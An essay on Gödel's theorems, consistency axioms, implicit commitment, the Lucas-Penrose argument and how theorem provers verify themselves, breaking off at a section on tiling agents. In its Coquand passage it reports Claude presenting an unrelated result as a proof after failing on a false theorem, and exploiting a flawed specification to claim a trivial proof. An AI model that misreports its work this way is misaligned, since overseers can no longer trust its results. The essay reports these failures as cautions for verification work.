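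Turing proved that for every true sentence A of the form "for every x, F(x)", where a computation can check F for any given number, the stages can be written so that the theory at ω + 1, starting from PA, proves A. But repetition alone can't settle every such question, and a simplified version of his trick shows why. It uses a list that contains the axioms of PA, plus 0 = 1 if some number lacks F. Since A is true, no number lacks F, and the list is exactly PA's. But PA can prove that if some number did lack F, then 0 = 1 would be on the list and the theory would be inconsistent. So the consistency sentence that uses this description implies A, and whoever adds it as an axiom can prove A with almost no further work.

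In Turing's construction, such a description becomes available at stage ω + 1. Turing called his own theorem "of no value" and gave Fermat's last theorem, then unproved, as his example. If Fermat's last theorem was true, the method could prove it, but only because "the truth of the theorem would really be assumed" in the choice of notation. Someone who doubted Fermat's last theorem would have no reason to believe that the doctored list was PA's list.

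The same thing can happen with orderings. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent by elementary reasoning plus one strong assumption, that a certain ordering of length ε₀, an ordinal far beyond ω, has no infinite descending sequence. It would be natural to measure a theory by the length of the shortest ordering that suffices for such a proof. Georg Kreisel showed that this fails, with an ordering that Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024), in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*, write out in full. Take the numbers in their usual order up to and including the first counterexample to A, and put all the later numbers after it in reverse. If the first counterexample were 5, the ordering would be

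0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, …, 8, 7, 6

and one could go down from 6 to 7 to 8 for ever. If A is true there is no counterexample, and the ordering is just the usual one. A program can compare any two numbers in it without knowing whether A is true. But to assume that the ordering has no infinite descent is to assume A. With Con(T) in the place of A, an ordering no longer than that of the natural numbers "proves" the consistency of any consistent theory T.

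Solomon Feferman extended Turing's idea in 1962 by adding uniform reflection instead of consistency sentences. For each formula φ, uniform reflection gives the axiom "for every x, if T proves φ(x), then φ(x)". With suitable notations, the resulting sequence proves every true sentence of arithmetic. Turing had conjectured that the weaker principle □A → A would do this, and Feferman showed that it wouldn't. In *Feferman's completeness theorem*, Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024) work out how long the sequence has to be. If a true sentence starts with "for every" and has 2n + 1 alternating blocks of "for every" and "there is", a sequence of length ωⁿ + 1 is enough to prove it. They read the theorem as a negative result. A cleverly chosen notation reaches any truth within a known bound, so the number of steps does not measure how much a truth requires. No single notation can reach every truth,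 because the result would be a consistent theory, with axioms that a program can list, that proves every true sentence of arithmetic, and Gödel's theorem rules that out.

In practice, logicians avoid the problem by using notations they recognise as natural, and then the number of steps does track a theory's strength. But nobody has a general mathematical definition of "natural". Beklemishev and Pakhomov tried to find one by requiring that simple automata can recognise the ordering, but concluded that this did not solve the problem. So at the infinite stages a person still has to judge which notation is natural, and that judgement can add as much information as any axiom.

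### Three axioms one could add to PA

If PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers, the consequences of adding another axiom depend heavily on which one it is.

| Added to PA | Is it true? | Is the new theory consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| Con(PA) | Yes | Yes |
| "There is a largest number" | No | No |
| ¬Con(PA) | No | Yes |

Con(PA) is useful as well as true. When F is checkable as before, Con(PA) lets us infer "every x has F" from "PA proves that every x has F". PA alone doesn't allow that inference in general.

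Adding the axiom that there is a largest number to PA creates a contradiction, because PA proves that every number has a larger successor. A theory that proves both B and ¬B also proves every statement C, because "B or C" follows from B, and C follows from "B or C" and ¬B. Such a theory is worthless, but a search for contradictions can at least reveal the problem.

No such search will succeed with ¬Con(PA). A program that goes through all PA-proofs one by one and halts if it reaches a proof of 0 = 1 will never halt, but PA + ¬Con(PA) proves that it does. For every specific number n, the theory also proves that the program does not halt within n steps. These theorems do not produce a contradiction, because any proof can use only finitely many of these bounds, which leaves open that the program halts after the largest of them.

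Running the program doesn't help either. The theory predicts that the program will halt but gives no date, so even a century without a halt wouldn't refute it. The rival axiom, Con(PA), is true, but if it were false, the program would eventually halt and refute it. Spot checks on the theory's theorems of the form "for every x, F(x)", with F checkable, won't reveal the false axiom either, because a consistent theory that contains PA proves only true sentences of that form.

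If a theory proves its own inconsistency, as PA + ¬Con(PA) does, a careful outsider can tell that it has a false theorem. If the theory is consistent, the theorem that it is inconsistent is false, and if it is inconsistent, it also proves 0 = 1. But a theory with a false axiom need not prove its own inconsistency. Suppose that standard set theory is consistent, and that we add to PA the false axiom that set theory is inconsistent. The resulting theory is consistent and does not prove its own inconsistency. If it did, PA would prove that if PA is consistent, so is set theory. Set theory proves Con(PA), so it would then prove its own consistency, which it cannot do if it is consistent.

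In *Incompleteness ex machina*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2018) draws the minimum requirement from cases like these. He says that even someone who thinks the more exotic questions of set theory have no right answer should want axioms whose consequences for ordinary arithmetic are true. If such axioms imply that a machine halts, it halts, which consistency doesn't guarantee.

### Grounds for accepting an axiom

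Bertrand Russell wrote in *Introduction to Mathematical Philosophy* (1919) that postulating what we want has "the advantages of theft over honest toil". He had in mind mathematicians who noticed that no fraction has a square of exactly 2 and postulated a number to fill the gap. The honest toil was to define real numbers as sets of fractions and prove that they fill the gap. This still relies on axioms about sets, but it is an improvement because those axioms support much more of mathematics.

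In a 1907 paper on what he called the regressive method, Russell had already considered what could support the most basic axioms. He pointed out that people come to believe abstract premises because 2 + 2 = 4 and many other evident truths follow from them, and nothing evidently false does. Nobody believes 2 + 2 = 4 because a logician has derived it from those premises. Physicists come to accept a law in roughly the same way, and both methods have the same weakness, since different premises can have the same evident consequences.

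Kurt Gödel made a similar distinction in his 1947 essay on Cantor's continuum problem, which he later revised. People can accept some axioms because they spell out what a concept such as "set" already means. They might accept others for their success, if those axioms had enough checkable consequences and solved enough problems. The philosopher Penelope Maddy calls the first kind of support intrinsic and the second extrinsic, and has documented how set theorists use both. Brauer (2022) reports in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* that philosophers now widely accept that self-evidence is not the only ground for an axiom.

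Neither kind of justification rules out a contradiction. Gottlob Frege based arithmetic on a principle that amounts to saying that every property determines a set, the set of things that have it. The principle is a natural thought about sets, and it had good consequences, since Frege derived the basic laws of arithmetic from it. But Bertrand Russell showed that it also implies that there is a set of all sets that are not members of themselves, which would be a member of itself exactly when it was not. Since every statement follows from a contradiction in Frege's logic, his system could also prove the negations of those laws.

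Walsh discusses a more specific extrinsic rule, which Maddy proposed for set theory, of preferring axioms that increase a theory's power to interpret other theories. For most theories of interest, this is equivalent to preferring greater consistency strength, where one theory is at least as strong as another if its consistency implies the other's. The rule correctly favors adding Con(PA) to PA over adding ¬Con(PA), because Con(PA) makes the theory stronger, while PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent if PA is. However, logicians can construct sentences for which both the sentence and its negation add strength, and following the rule for both would produce a contradiction. This doesn't trouble set theorists much, because the known examples are artificial. So the rule works for natural axioms, but nobody has defined "natural" here either.

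These methods suit axioms that aim to describe numbers or sets. Aaronson distinguishes these axioms from those for a particular subject, such as geometry or groups, where the test is whether they capture the phenomena people care about and leave out the ones they don't. A robot's braking figure is closer to the second kind, and it has hardly any intrinsic support. It needs evidence from the world, because the meaning of "brake" can't tell anyone that a certain wheel on a certain floor will deliver 4 m/s².

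### Does accepting a theory commit one to its consistency?

Some philosophers think Con(T) needs no justification beyond that for T's axioms. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts the axioms of T is already committed to some statements that T cannot prove, such as Con(T). It sounds odd, for example, to say "I accept these axioms, but they may be contradictory". If the thesis is right, adding Con(T) from outside only makes explicit a commitment the person already had.

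Brauer defends a version about certainty, where being mathematically certain of something means having no mathematical reason to doubt it. Suppose someone is certain of the axioms of T but doubts "if T proves A, then A". The doubt requires a plausible scenario in which A follows from the axioms but is false. Valid reasoning doesn't lead from truths to a falsehood, so some axiom would also have to be false in that scenario. But the person is certain of the axioms, so there is no such plausible scenario and no mathematical reason for the doubt. Brauer also requires that the person recognise the description of T's axioms as a list of things they accept, which rules out Turing's doctored lists.

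Brauer's argument has a gap that depends on what counts as a scenario. If PA is consistent, then all its axioms and ¬Con(PA) are true together in some of the nonstandard structures that Artemov appeals to. The argument works only if "proof" means an actual finite proof and "number" means an actual natural number. Most people do mean that, but it is an extra belief about what PA describes, which the axioms don't contain.

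A more formal argument reaches a similar place from assumptions that look weaker. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, start from two principles:

- *Invariance.* If a simple procedure turns every proof in one theory into a proof of the same sentence in another, then whoever accepts the second theory has all the commitments that come with the first.
- *Reflection.* If a very weak theory can verify that A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on are all axioms of T, then whoever accepts T is committed to "for every x, A(x)".

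The argument then uses explicit reflection, Artemov's name for the fact that, for any particular numbers m and n, PA proves "if m codes a proof of φ(n), then φ(n)". Adding all these conditionals to PA as axioms gives a theory that proves nothing PA didn't already prove. By Reflection, someone who accepts this theory is committed to the general statement that the conditional holds for every m and n, which is uniform reflection for φ. By Invariance, someone who accepts PA is committed to it too. If φ is the sentence 0 = 1, the result is Con(PA).

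The only substantive step is the one from "each instance" to "every number at once". Gödel's theorem shows that PA alone cannot justify this step, and the principle called Reflection assumes it. Accepting it is very reasonable for someone who thinks the axioms describe the ordinary numbers, but rejecting it doesn't contradict anything in PA.

Walter Dean thinks some people may reasonably refuse this commitment, because certain views about the foundations of mathematics justify one theory and nothing stronger. Examples are William Tait's version of finitism and Daniel Isaacson's view that PA has a special status among theories of arithmetic. Someone who accepts PA only on Isaacson's grounds has no grounds for accepting Con(PA). Brauer replies that the finitist cannot recognise the whole theory as something they accept, so the thesis doesn't apply to them, but concedes that Isaacson's view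 defeats the thesis in its most general form. Nicolai and Piazza, in *The implicit commitment of arithmetical theories and its semantic core*, also find the usual reading of implicit commitment incompatible with established positions, and look for a weaker commitment that such positions could share.

The theory PA + ¬Con(PA) is a problem for unrestricted versions of the thesis, which imply that anyone who accepts it is committed to a contradiction. Since one can object that nobody sensible accepts that theory, Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, looks for a more reasonable one. His example adds to PA a truth predicate that obeys the usual rules for "not", "and" and "every", even for sentences that themselves mention truth. This theory proves the same arithmetical sentences as PA. We can then add the statement that everything the theory proves is true,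 add the same statement about the enlarged theory, and so on. After any finite number of rounds, all the arithmetical theorems are still true. But if we combine the theories from all the finite rounds and add the statement about the combined theory, the result is inconsistent. If the thesis is right and applies at every stage, anyone who accepted the harmless original theory was committed to a contradiction without knowing it.

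Halbach grants that the starting theory could be called unreasonable, but says it is hard to explain why without looking ahead to the contradiction. He suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". In his view, people who accept PA soon picture a structure that satisfies it or adopt a theory of truth, informally prove that PA is sound, and then forget that they used anything extra. In *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, Heck (2025) is also unconvinced by the arguments she examines for implicit commitment. She proposes that a proof of soundness is better seen as explaining why a reflection principle is true than as justifying it.

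The disagreement is partly about what "accept" means. Someone who believes PA's axioms are true of the ordinary numbers needs to assume little more to accept Con(PA), and the thesis is close to right about that person. But the thesis only passes on whatever justification the axioms already had, so it gives someone who is unsure about the axioms no reason to accept them.

### Do people see a consistency that machines cannot?

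The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from 1959 onwards that Gödel's theorem shows that minds differ from machines. Suppose somebody claims that a certain machine is a complete model of Lucas's mind. A machine that derives arithmetical sentences by fixed rules amounts to a formal system F. By Gödel's theorem, there is a sentence G that is equivalent, in F, to the claim that F does not prove G. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, so G is true. Lucas argued that he can see that G is true but the machine can't prove it, so the machine is not a complete model of his mind.

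Machines can follow one step of Lucas's argument. As Feferman sets out, PA itself proves "if F is consistent, then G". To conclude G, Lucas has to add that F is consistent. Hilary Putnam raised this objection when Lucas first tried the argument on him.

Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, gives several replies. One is to ask the person who built the model whether it can prove G. If it can, it is inconsistent and not a plausible model of a mind. If it can't, it must be consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything, and so G is true. This reasoning is valid, but the builder may not know whether the model can prove G. The model never proves G if and only if it is consistent, so the builder has no better way of knowing the first than the second.

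Lucas also points to Gentzen's proof as a case in which people established PA's consistency. The proof assumes something that PA cannot prove, and a machine with that assumption among its axioms can give the same proof. Lucas admits that a doubter can question the wider principles behind such proofs, and mentions Frege's set theory as a reason for caution.

His remaining argument is that an inconsistent system proves every sentence, whereas people are selective about what they assert. But a person can hold inconsistent principles for years without deriving anything absurd from them. Frege published the first volume of his system in 1893 and didn't learn of the contradiction until Russell wrote to him in 1902, and in the meantime he did not assert that 0 = 1.

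I. J. Good objected to Lucas that a machine could keep adding its own consistency sentence. Lucas answered that the additions continue into the infinite ordinals, which no algorithm can name in full, whereas people can invent new names by ingenuity. Turing's work makes this weak evidence of a human advantage. A new name is useful only to somebody who knows that it describes a genuine ordinal, and in Kreisel's example knowing that is the same as knowing whether the theorem in question is true. Feferman agrees with Penrose that no algorithm can systematise all the stages in advance, but this doesn't show that people can.

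Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* sets out Penrose's later argument step by step. Suppose that a formal system F captures everything that I can know to be true. I know that I am sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, but F′ cannot prove it. The doubtful premise is "I know that I am sound". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists the objections that people cannot establish their own consistency or may be inconsistent. Penrose's mistake about adding consistency sentences is a small example of how experts misjudge consistency, though Feferman says that such errors do not by themselves refute the argument.

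Feferman did not believe that the mind is a computer, but he thought the argument did nothing to support his view. Krajewski's *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem* (2020) likewise concludes that Gödel's theorems alone do not refute mechanism, and attributes this opinion to Gödel and other leading logicians. In a 1951 lecture that Lucas quotes, Gödel asserted that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that are absolutely unsolvable. He seems to have hoped that the first was true, but he did not claim to have proved it.

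Aaronson replies that people are no more absolutely certain than a machine would be that the systems they use are consistent. There is no infallible algorithm for deciding which unproved sentences to adopt as axioms, and there is no sign that people have an infallible method either, but people and machines can do well without one.

### What an outside judge can add

People have good reasons to believe that PA is consistent, and a machine could use the same ones. Its axioms seem plainly true of the numbers people count with. Gentzen derived its consistency from a different assumption. Mathematicians have used PA intensively for about a century without meeting a contradiction, which would be surprising if one were easy to find. None of these reasons is a proof from PA's own axioms, and each has some weight because it doesn't simply repeat them.

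The same standard applies to an inspector who approves the robot's braking figure of 4 m/s². In the formal proof, the approval is one more axiom and doesn't make the proof any sounder. It is evidence for the figure only if the inspector would have been less likely to give it had the figure been false. An inspector who only checks the steps of the proof would find them all correct even if the robot were on the wet floor, where its wheels can manage only 2 m/s². An inspector who drives the robot across that floor and measures its stopping distance will refuse to approve the figure. The second inspector has no insight into the axioms that the first inspector and the prover lack, and a sensor on the robot could have taken the same measurement.

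## How far can a theorem prover check itself?

A check that a prover makes of itself or of another prover is evidence of soundness only if a faulty prover would probably have failed it, as with the inspector's drive across the wet floor. The kernel's code can contain a mistake, or the logic it implements can be inconsistent. Even if neither has a fault, the axioms and definitions that users add can be false or contradictory, like the rounding axioms that Z3 detected.

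### Small kernels

Provers are large programs, but most of their code only helps people find proofs. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that users don't have to trust that code, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof it produces. HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic, in which one can say "for every function" as well as "for every number". Its kernel has about 400 lines of code, and the programming language prevents any other part of the prover from creating an object of the type "theorem". Some other provers write each proof out in full, so that a separate, much simpler program can check it.

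Small kernels have bugs too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. In *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, skybrian quotes the developers' account that the disproof had no missing steps but exploited a bug in how the kernel handled certain recursive data types. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a falsehood, and the developers had a fix within an hour of that report. A list of the axioms behind a proof can't reveal this kind of fault, because the mistake is in the checking.

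### Harrison's two proofs

In 2006 Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel. Since Gödel's theorem rules out a proof of HOL's consistency within HOL, he proved two nearby results:

- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL with one extra axiom proves that all of HOL is consistent.

Both proofs describe HOL's formulas and rules as data, assign a set to every type, and show that each rule preserves truth. Some formula is false under this interpretation, so the rules can't prove it, which means the logic is consistent.

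The two results differ because they use different sets. HOL's axiom of infinity is that some function sends different individuals to different individuals but misses at least one. On the natural numbers, "add one" is such a function, since it never gives 0. No function on a finite set does this. For example, sending three individuals to three different places in the set uses up all three.

Without the axiom of infinity, a model needs only a single individual. Every type built from it and the two truth values is finite. For example, there are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 from those 4 to truth values. All these types fit inside one infinite set, and HOL can prove that such a set exists. With the axiom of infinity, the model must contain the natural numbers, the sets of natural numbers, the sets of those sets, and so on without end. HOL cannot prove that any one of its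 types is large enough to hold all of these, so Harrison added an axiom that one is. Standard set theory proves that sets of this size exist, so the added axiom isn't exotic.

Neither result will persuade someone who doubts HOL, but Harrison argues that they cover the errors people actually make. Almost all the implementation bugs in HOL provers had involved renaming variables, and such bugs cause contradictions with or without an axiom of infinity. For example, a function might ignore its input x, a truth value, and return a different variable that is also called x and whose type is still open. If a program sets that type to "truth value" without renaming anything, the function will return its input instead. An attempt to prove the soundness of a kernel that did this would fail. This makes Harrison's check more informative than a selector proof of consistency, which exists whether or not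 the theory is consistent.

A bug in HOL Light might still have helped it to prove, wrongly, that it has no bugs. Harrison thought it unlikely that an error nobody had seen elsewhere would turn up in this particular proof. HOL Light can also export its proofs to be checked in Isabelle/HOL, which has a similar logic but very different code. The larger gaps were in Harrison's model of the program. He left out the rules by which users make definitions, and he treated the program as a collection of mathematical functions, although he knew of at least one weakness in the real programming language, which allows text strings to change after the kernel has checked them.

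### What Gödel's theorem leaves alone

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, has pointed out that people can verify a proof checker's code in the checker's own logic. They would prove that the program accepts a formula only if the checker's rules derive it. This is an ordinary claim about software, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent them from proving it. The claim can be true even if the rules are inconsistent.

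Kumar, Arthan and colleagues extend this reasoning from the code to the rules in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*. They call a rule sound if its conclusion holds in every model where its premises hold. This definition doesn't require any model to exist, so HOL can prove that its own rules are sound. It can't prove that its axioms have a model, because that would imply its own consistency.

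This fits Harrison's results well. One can verify in HOL that the code follows the rules and that the rules preserve truth. Only the claim that the full set of axioms has a model needs something stronger, which Harrison's extra axiom supplies. But verifying the code alone would give rather little assurance. Early versions of the HOL prover had an unsound rule for definitions, and a program that followed it exactly would have passed verification.

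Kumar and colleagues also covered the rules for definitions that Harrison had left out. They stated the existence of a large universe as an assumption in their theorems instead of adding an axiom to HOL, so anyone can see which results depend on it. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) later reduced this to a standard assumption from set theory that a very large set exists.

### Where a stronger logic becomes necessary

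*HOL in HOL* (Benzmüller and Kirchner, 2026) located the boundary between Harrison's two results more exactly. It described a core version of higher-order logic inside Isabelle/HOL and sorted results about it into a first tier that plain Isabelle/HOL can prove and a second that needs an added universe of sets.

The consistency of the logic without infinity is on the first tier because it can be proved using a model with one individual. The logic's consistency is also on the first tier when all of these sentences are added: "there is at least 1 individual", "there are at least 2 individuals", and so on for every number. No finite model satisfies all of them together, but the argument doesn't need to construct an infinite one, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of them. If the largest number in such a proof were 50, a model with 50 individuals would make every sentence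 in the proof true, including the contradiction, which is impossible.

The axiom of infinity that Harrison removed is on the second tier. It is a single sentence with no finite model, so the trick with 50 individuals fails. Benzmüller and Kirchner therefore draw the boundary between sentences that have finite models and those that don't.

The axiom of infinity and the full set of "at least n" sentences both require infinitely many individuals, but they are not equivalent. The axiom implies every one of the sentences, but all the sentences together do not imply the axiom. Benzmüller and Kirchner prove this with a model that has infinitely many individuals but comparatively few functions. The model lacks the function that the axiom requires, which sends different individuals to different individuals and sends none to at least one of them.

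The added universe is used only to show that the axiom of infinity is consistent. Given that fact, plain Isabelle/HOL can build a model of the axiom by itself. The claim that plain Isabelle/HOL cannot prove the second-tier result once choice is also included rests on Gödel's theorem and on an argument that Benzmüller and Kirchner gave on paper but did not formalise.

Even in the first tier, a logic does not quite certify itself, because Isabelle/HOL has an axiom of infinity and the logic it is used to certify does not. The result is still useful to people who work in the weaker logic.

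### Down to the machine code

A correct kernel can still go wrong if the software underneath runs it incorrectly. Davis and Myreen (2015), in *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, addressed this problem for Milawa, a prover whose kernel is 1,700 lines of Lisp. Ordinary systems for running such languages have 15 to 50 megabytes of source code, so they wrote their own, called Jitawa, with 8,200 lines of verified machine code. Using the prover HOL4, they proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its kernel follows the logic, and that Jitawa runs the kernel correctly. It follows that if Milawa runs on Jitawa and reports a formula as proved, the formula is true under the semantics of Milawa's logic. They needed no extra axiom because HOL is stronger than Milawa's logic.

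Milawa can also replace its own proof checker. It starts with one that checks very small proof steps, then moves through ten more powerful ones in turn. Before each change, the current checker must accept a proof that the next one is sound. The HOL4 theorem guarantees that the formulas Milawa reports are true, however anyone uses this mechanism.

However, the theorem allows Milawa to stop with an error message at any time, so a program that always did so immediately would satisfy it. The proof could not rule out that Milawa was such a program, so Davis and Myreen ran it, and it went through its whole series of checkers without an error.

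The work uncovered two minor bugs but no way to prove a falsehood. Both bugs were printed in Davis's dissertation and had gone unnoticed, although he had deliberately kept the kernel simple and many careful people had read it. Davis and Myreen say a sceptic could still doubt HOL4, their model of the processor, the operating system, and whether their definitions mean what they intended. The two systems took about four person-years to develop and verify.

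Candle does the same for a full copy of HOL Light. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, every theorem that Candle's machine code exports is valid in higher-order logic. The guarantee covers only what appears on an output channel that the kernel controls, since anybody can write a program that prints "theorem" before a false sentence. It also assumes that a large enough universe of sets exists. The proof again relies on HOL4, which nobody has verified to the same depth. But Kumar and colleagues point out that HOL4 can export its proofs for other programs to check. A prover could also replay the proof of its own correctness, though they admit that a flaw in the prover might make it accept a bad proof.

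### Rocq and Lean

Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean use richer logics, in which the kernel often has to check whether two expressions compute to the same result. *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) compares attempts to verify such kernels. MetaRocq (formerly MetaCoq) went furthest. Its developers proved, for a logic close to Rocq's, that a checker always finishes, accepts every correct proof, and rejects every incorrect one.

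They had to take normalisation, the claim that every computation in the logic eventually ends, as an axiom. If every proof can be computed down to a simplest form, the logic is consistent, because no proof in simplest form proves a falsehood. A proof of normalisation in Rocq would therefore let Rocq prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if Rocq is consistent.

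Lean4Lean is a checker for Lean, written in Lean, that can do what the official kernel does. As of early 2025, its developers had described the logic it was meant to implement but had not yet proved that it did so. In November 2026 Benzmüller and Kirchner still described part of the theory of Lean's logic, the rules for when two expressions count as equal, as unsettled. They also cite a proof that Lean's logic is consistent if standard set theory with infinitely many additional large sets is consistent. Lean4Lean can already serve as a second check on proofs, since two separately written checkers are unlikely to share every bug. But it can't reveal a flaw in the logic itself, because it implements the same logic.

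### Definitions and bare axioms

All these guarantees weaken once users add axioms. The consistency theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers everything users build from HOL's own axioms through definitions, but explicitly excludes any further axiom.

Definitions are safer because they only introduce abbreviations. Suppose c is a new name for an existing expression t, and a proof uses the equation c = t to reach a conclusion that doesn't mention c. Replacing c with t throughout the proof gives a proof of the same conclusion without the definition. Logicians call such an extension conservative, meaning that it adds no theorems in the old vocabulary. It therefore can't add a contradiction.

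This holds only if the prover strictly limits what counts as a definition. Harrison reports that early versions of HOL accepted definitions in which the right-hand side depended on an unspecified type that the new name did not mention. For example, one could define c as "any two things of type α are equal". Then c is true if α has one element and false if α is the type of truth values. Since c doesn't mention α, it is the same statement in both cases, so the system is inconsistent.

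Recursive definitions carry a similar risk. Davis and Myreen give the example of a function f with f(x) = 1 + f(x). This implies f(0) = 1 + f(0), but Milawa proves that no number equals itself plus one. Before accepting a recursive definition, Milawa therefore requires a proof that the function always finishes.

No such tests apply to an added axiom, and people sometimes add one they know is false. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which uses Lean to verify eight programs in use on the Ethereum blockchain, discusses an example. Ethereum programs store data at addresses that a function called Keccak computes. It is convenient to assume that different inputs always give different addresses, and the developers of a system called DeepSEA adopted this as an axiom. They called it "actually false, but 'true enough'". Some inputs must share an output, because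 there are infinitely many possible inputs and only 2²⁵⁶ outputs. In a system that can carry out this counting argument, the axiom leads to a contradiction.

The Ethereum project avoids the axiom. Most of its theorems instead include the premise that the particular addresses they depend on are different. This takes more work, but the premise can be true, and people can check it for an actual history of transactions.

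### Listing the axioms

For a small theorem about odd numbers in Lean's manual, the command that lists axioms prints all three of the standard ones:

- *propext*: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- *Classical.choice*: one can pick an element from any type that has one.
- *Quot.sound*: when one groups things by a relation, related things land in the same group.

Rocq has a similar command, Print Assumptions. The list it prints can include the axiom that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. *Typechecking without Minimum Types* (2026) used Rocq to verify programs that check types. One part of the project uses a library that assumes this axiom, while another part uses no axioms.

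Some entries need a closer look because Lean can save time by running compiled code to settle a question, which means trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. The list used to show this as one general axiom, but Breitner (2026) announced in *Heads up* that each such computation would add its own axiom, stating the result that the compiled code produced.

The list can also be incomplete. The Ethereum project found that Lean's command may miss axioms that a theorem reaches through certain imported data types, and this was still an open issue as of October 2026. The team wrote a script that followed every dependency of all 102,116 items in their library and found only the three standard axioms. They also ran the whole library through Lean's kernel a second time. This can catch a step that skipped the kernel, but not a bug in the kernel, since both runs use the same one.

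### A checked proof of the wrong theorem

A theorem can pass all these checks and still not mean what its author thinks it means. The logician Thierry Coquand encountered this problem when he asked the AI model Claude to formalise Gödel's second incompleteness theorem in the prover Agda. *Auto formalisation of Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem in Binary Recursive Arithmetic* (Coquand, 2026) describes two failures. In the first, Claude worked alone for several days from a paper that contained a false theorem. When it couldn't prove that theorem, it announced that it had found another route and produced a result that had very little to do with Gödel's.

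The second failure is more instructive. Coquand switched to lecture notes from 1963, which use a function called thmT to list the theorems of a simple arithmetical theory T. The values thmT(0), thmT(1), thmT(2) and so on are meant to be the codes of exactly those formulas that T proves. "T is consistent" then becomes "for every x, thmT(x) is not the code of 0 = 1", and the theorem to prove is:

*If T proves that thmT(x) is never the code of 0 = 1, then T proves 0 = 1.*

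The notes stated formally that every theorem of T appears in the list. They did not state that the list contains only theorems of T, so the formalisation did not require this.

For example, suppose thmT lists every formula of the language, true or false. The list includes all the theorems, so it meets the stated requirement, but it also includes 0 = 1, say at position k.

1. T can compute thmT(k), so it proves that thmT(k) is the code of 0 = 1.
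2. Suppose that T also proves that thmT(x) is never the code of 0 = 1.
3. Putting k for x contradicts line 1, so T proves 0 = 1.

This proof of the italicised sentence is valid, but it has nothing to do with provability, because this thmT doesn't list what T proves. Claude similarly used the missing requirement to claim a very short proof of Gödel's theorem, in which every step was correct. Coquand concludes that language models can reason correctly from a wrong specification without detecting that it no longer captures the intended idea.

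In the final version, thmT returns the code of the theorem 0 = 0 whenever its input doesn't encode a proof, which keeps non-theorems out of the list. Proving Gödel's theorem then takes substantial work, and the development has about 50,000 lines of Agda, all written by Claude.

The final theorem is worded just like the trivial one: if T proves a certain formula about thmT, then T proves 0 = 1. The two differ in how thmT is defined, so a reader who looked only at the statement, or only at a list of axioms, could not tell which had been proved.

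### What people still have to read

Coquand's project shows how much a person can skip. Nobody has to read 50,000 lines of proof, because Agda checks them. The development contains no postulates, which is Agda's name for bare axioms. The theory T has fourteen axiom schemes and three rules:

| Part of T | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms for the basic functions | 7 | No successor is 0 |
| Axioms for equality | 4 | If a = b, then f(a) = f(b) |
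| Axioms of propositional logic | 3 | If A, then B implies A |
| Rules | 3 | Induction |

These axioms define which theory the theorem is about. Agda does not assume that they are true, as it would with postulates. A mistake in the list would therefore not let anyone prove a falsehood in Agda, but it would make the result a theorem about a different theory. So someone has to compare the list with the 1963 notes, and then read the definition of thmT and the final statement.

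The paper gives one property two names, so reading the names isn't enough. Claude also wrote the later sections of the paper, which Coquand reviewed, and one of them uses "soundness" to mean that every proof in T yields its theorem in the list. Coquand's own section calls this property "completeness", and the trivial version already had it. A separate clause about inputs that don't encode a proof keeps non-theorems out of the list.

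Other authors divide the work in a similar way. OpenAI's Codex helped complete some of the proof scripts for *Typechecking without Minimum Types*, and the authors reviewed the formal statements themselves. Benzmüller and Kirchner used Claude to draft proof scripts, which they revised, and to check that their informal statements matched the formal ones. The kernel can't catch mistakes in that check, although the authors take full responsibility for the result. People often misread formal statements too, so a second reader is useful even if it is a machine.

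If a theorem is about something outside mathematics, somebody also has to compare its definitions and premises with the world. *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* did this in several ways. It ran its formal model of Ethereum on 34,205 test cases, all of which passed. It also compared a proved formula for the fee units that a certain transaction uses with 3,748 real transactions, and the formula was right every time. The paper states that no theorem can establish that the model matches Ethereum.

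One of the authors' own premises was false. An earlier group of theorems assumed that the code of certain system programs contained no byte, at any position, that stands for a "call" or "create" instruction. One of those programs does contain such bytes, as part of its data. Lean had accepted the theorems, which were correct as conditionals, but their premise did not hold on the real network. The authors proved the premise false and replaced it with the premise that the official code is installed, which anyone can check by looking at the network.

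## Can an agent trust a successor that reasons from the same axioms?

Each time Milawa replaces its proof checker, it needs a proof that the new checker accepts only formulas with a proof in the original logic. A machine that rewrites its own decision-making code needs more than this, because it has to conclude that its successor's actions will be safe, not just that the successor will have proofs that they are safe.

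Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff took up this problem in a 2013 draft. Yudkowsky's announcement of the draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, introduces "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The most straightforward way to formalise such agents runs into Löb's theorem, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle.

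### Why a proof of a proof is not enough

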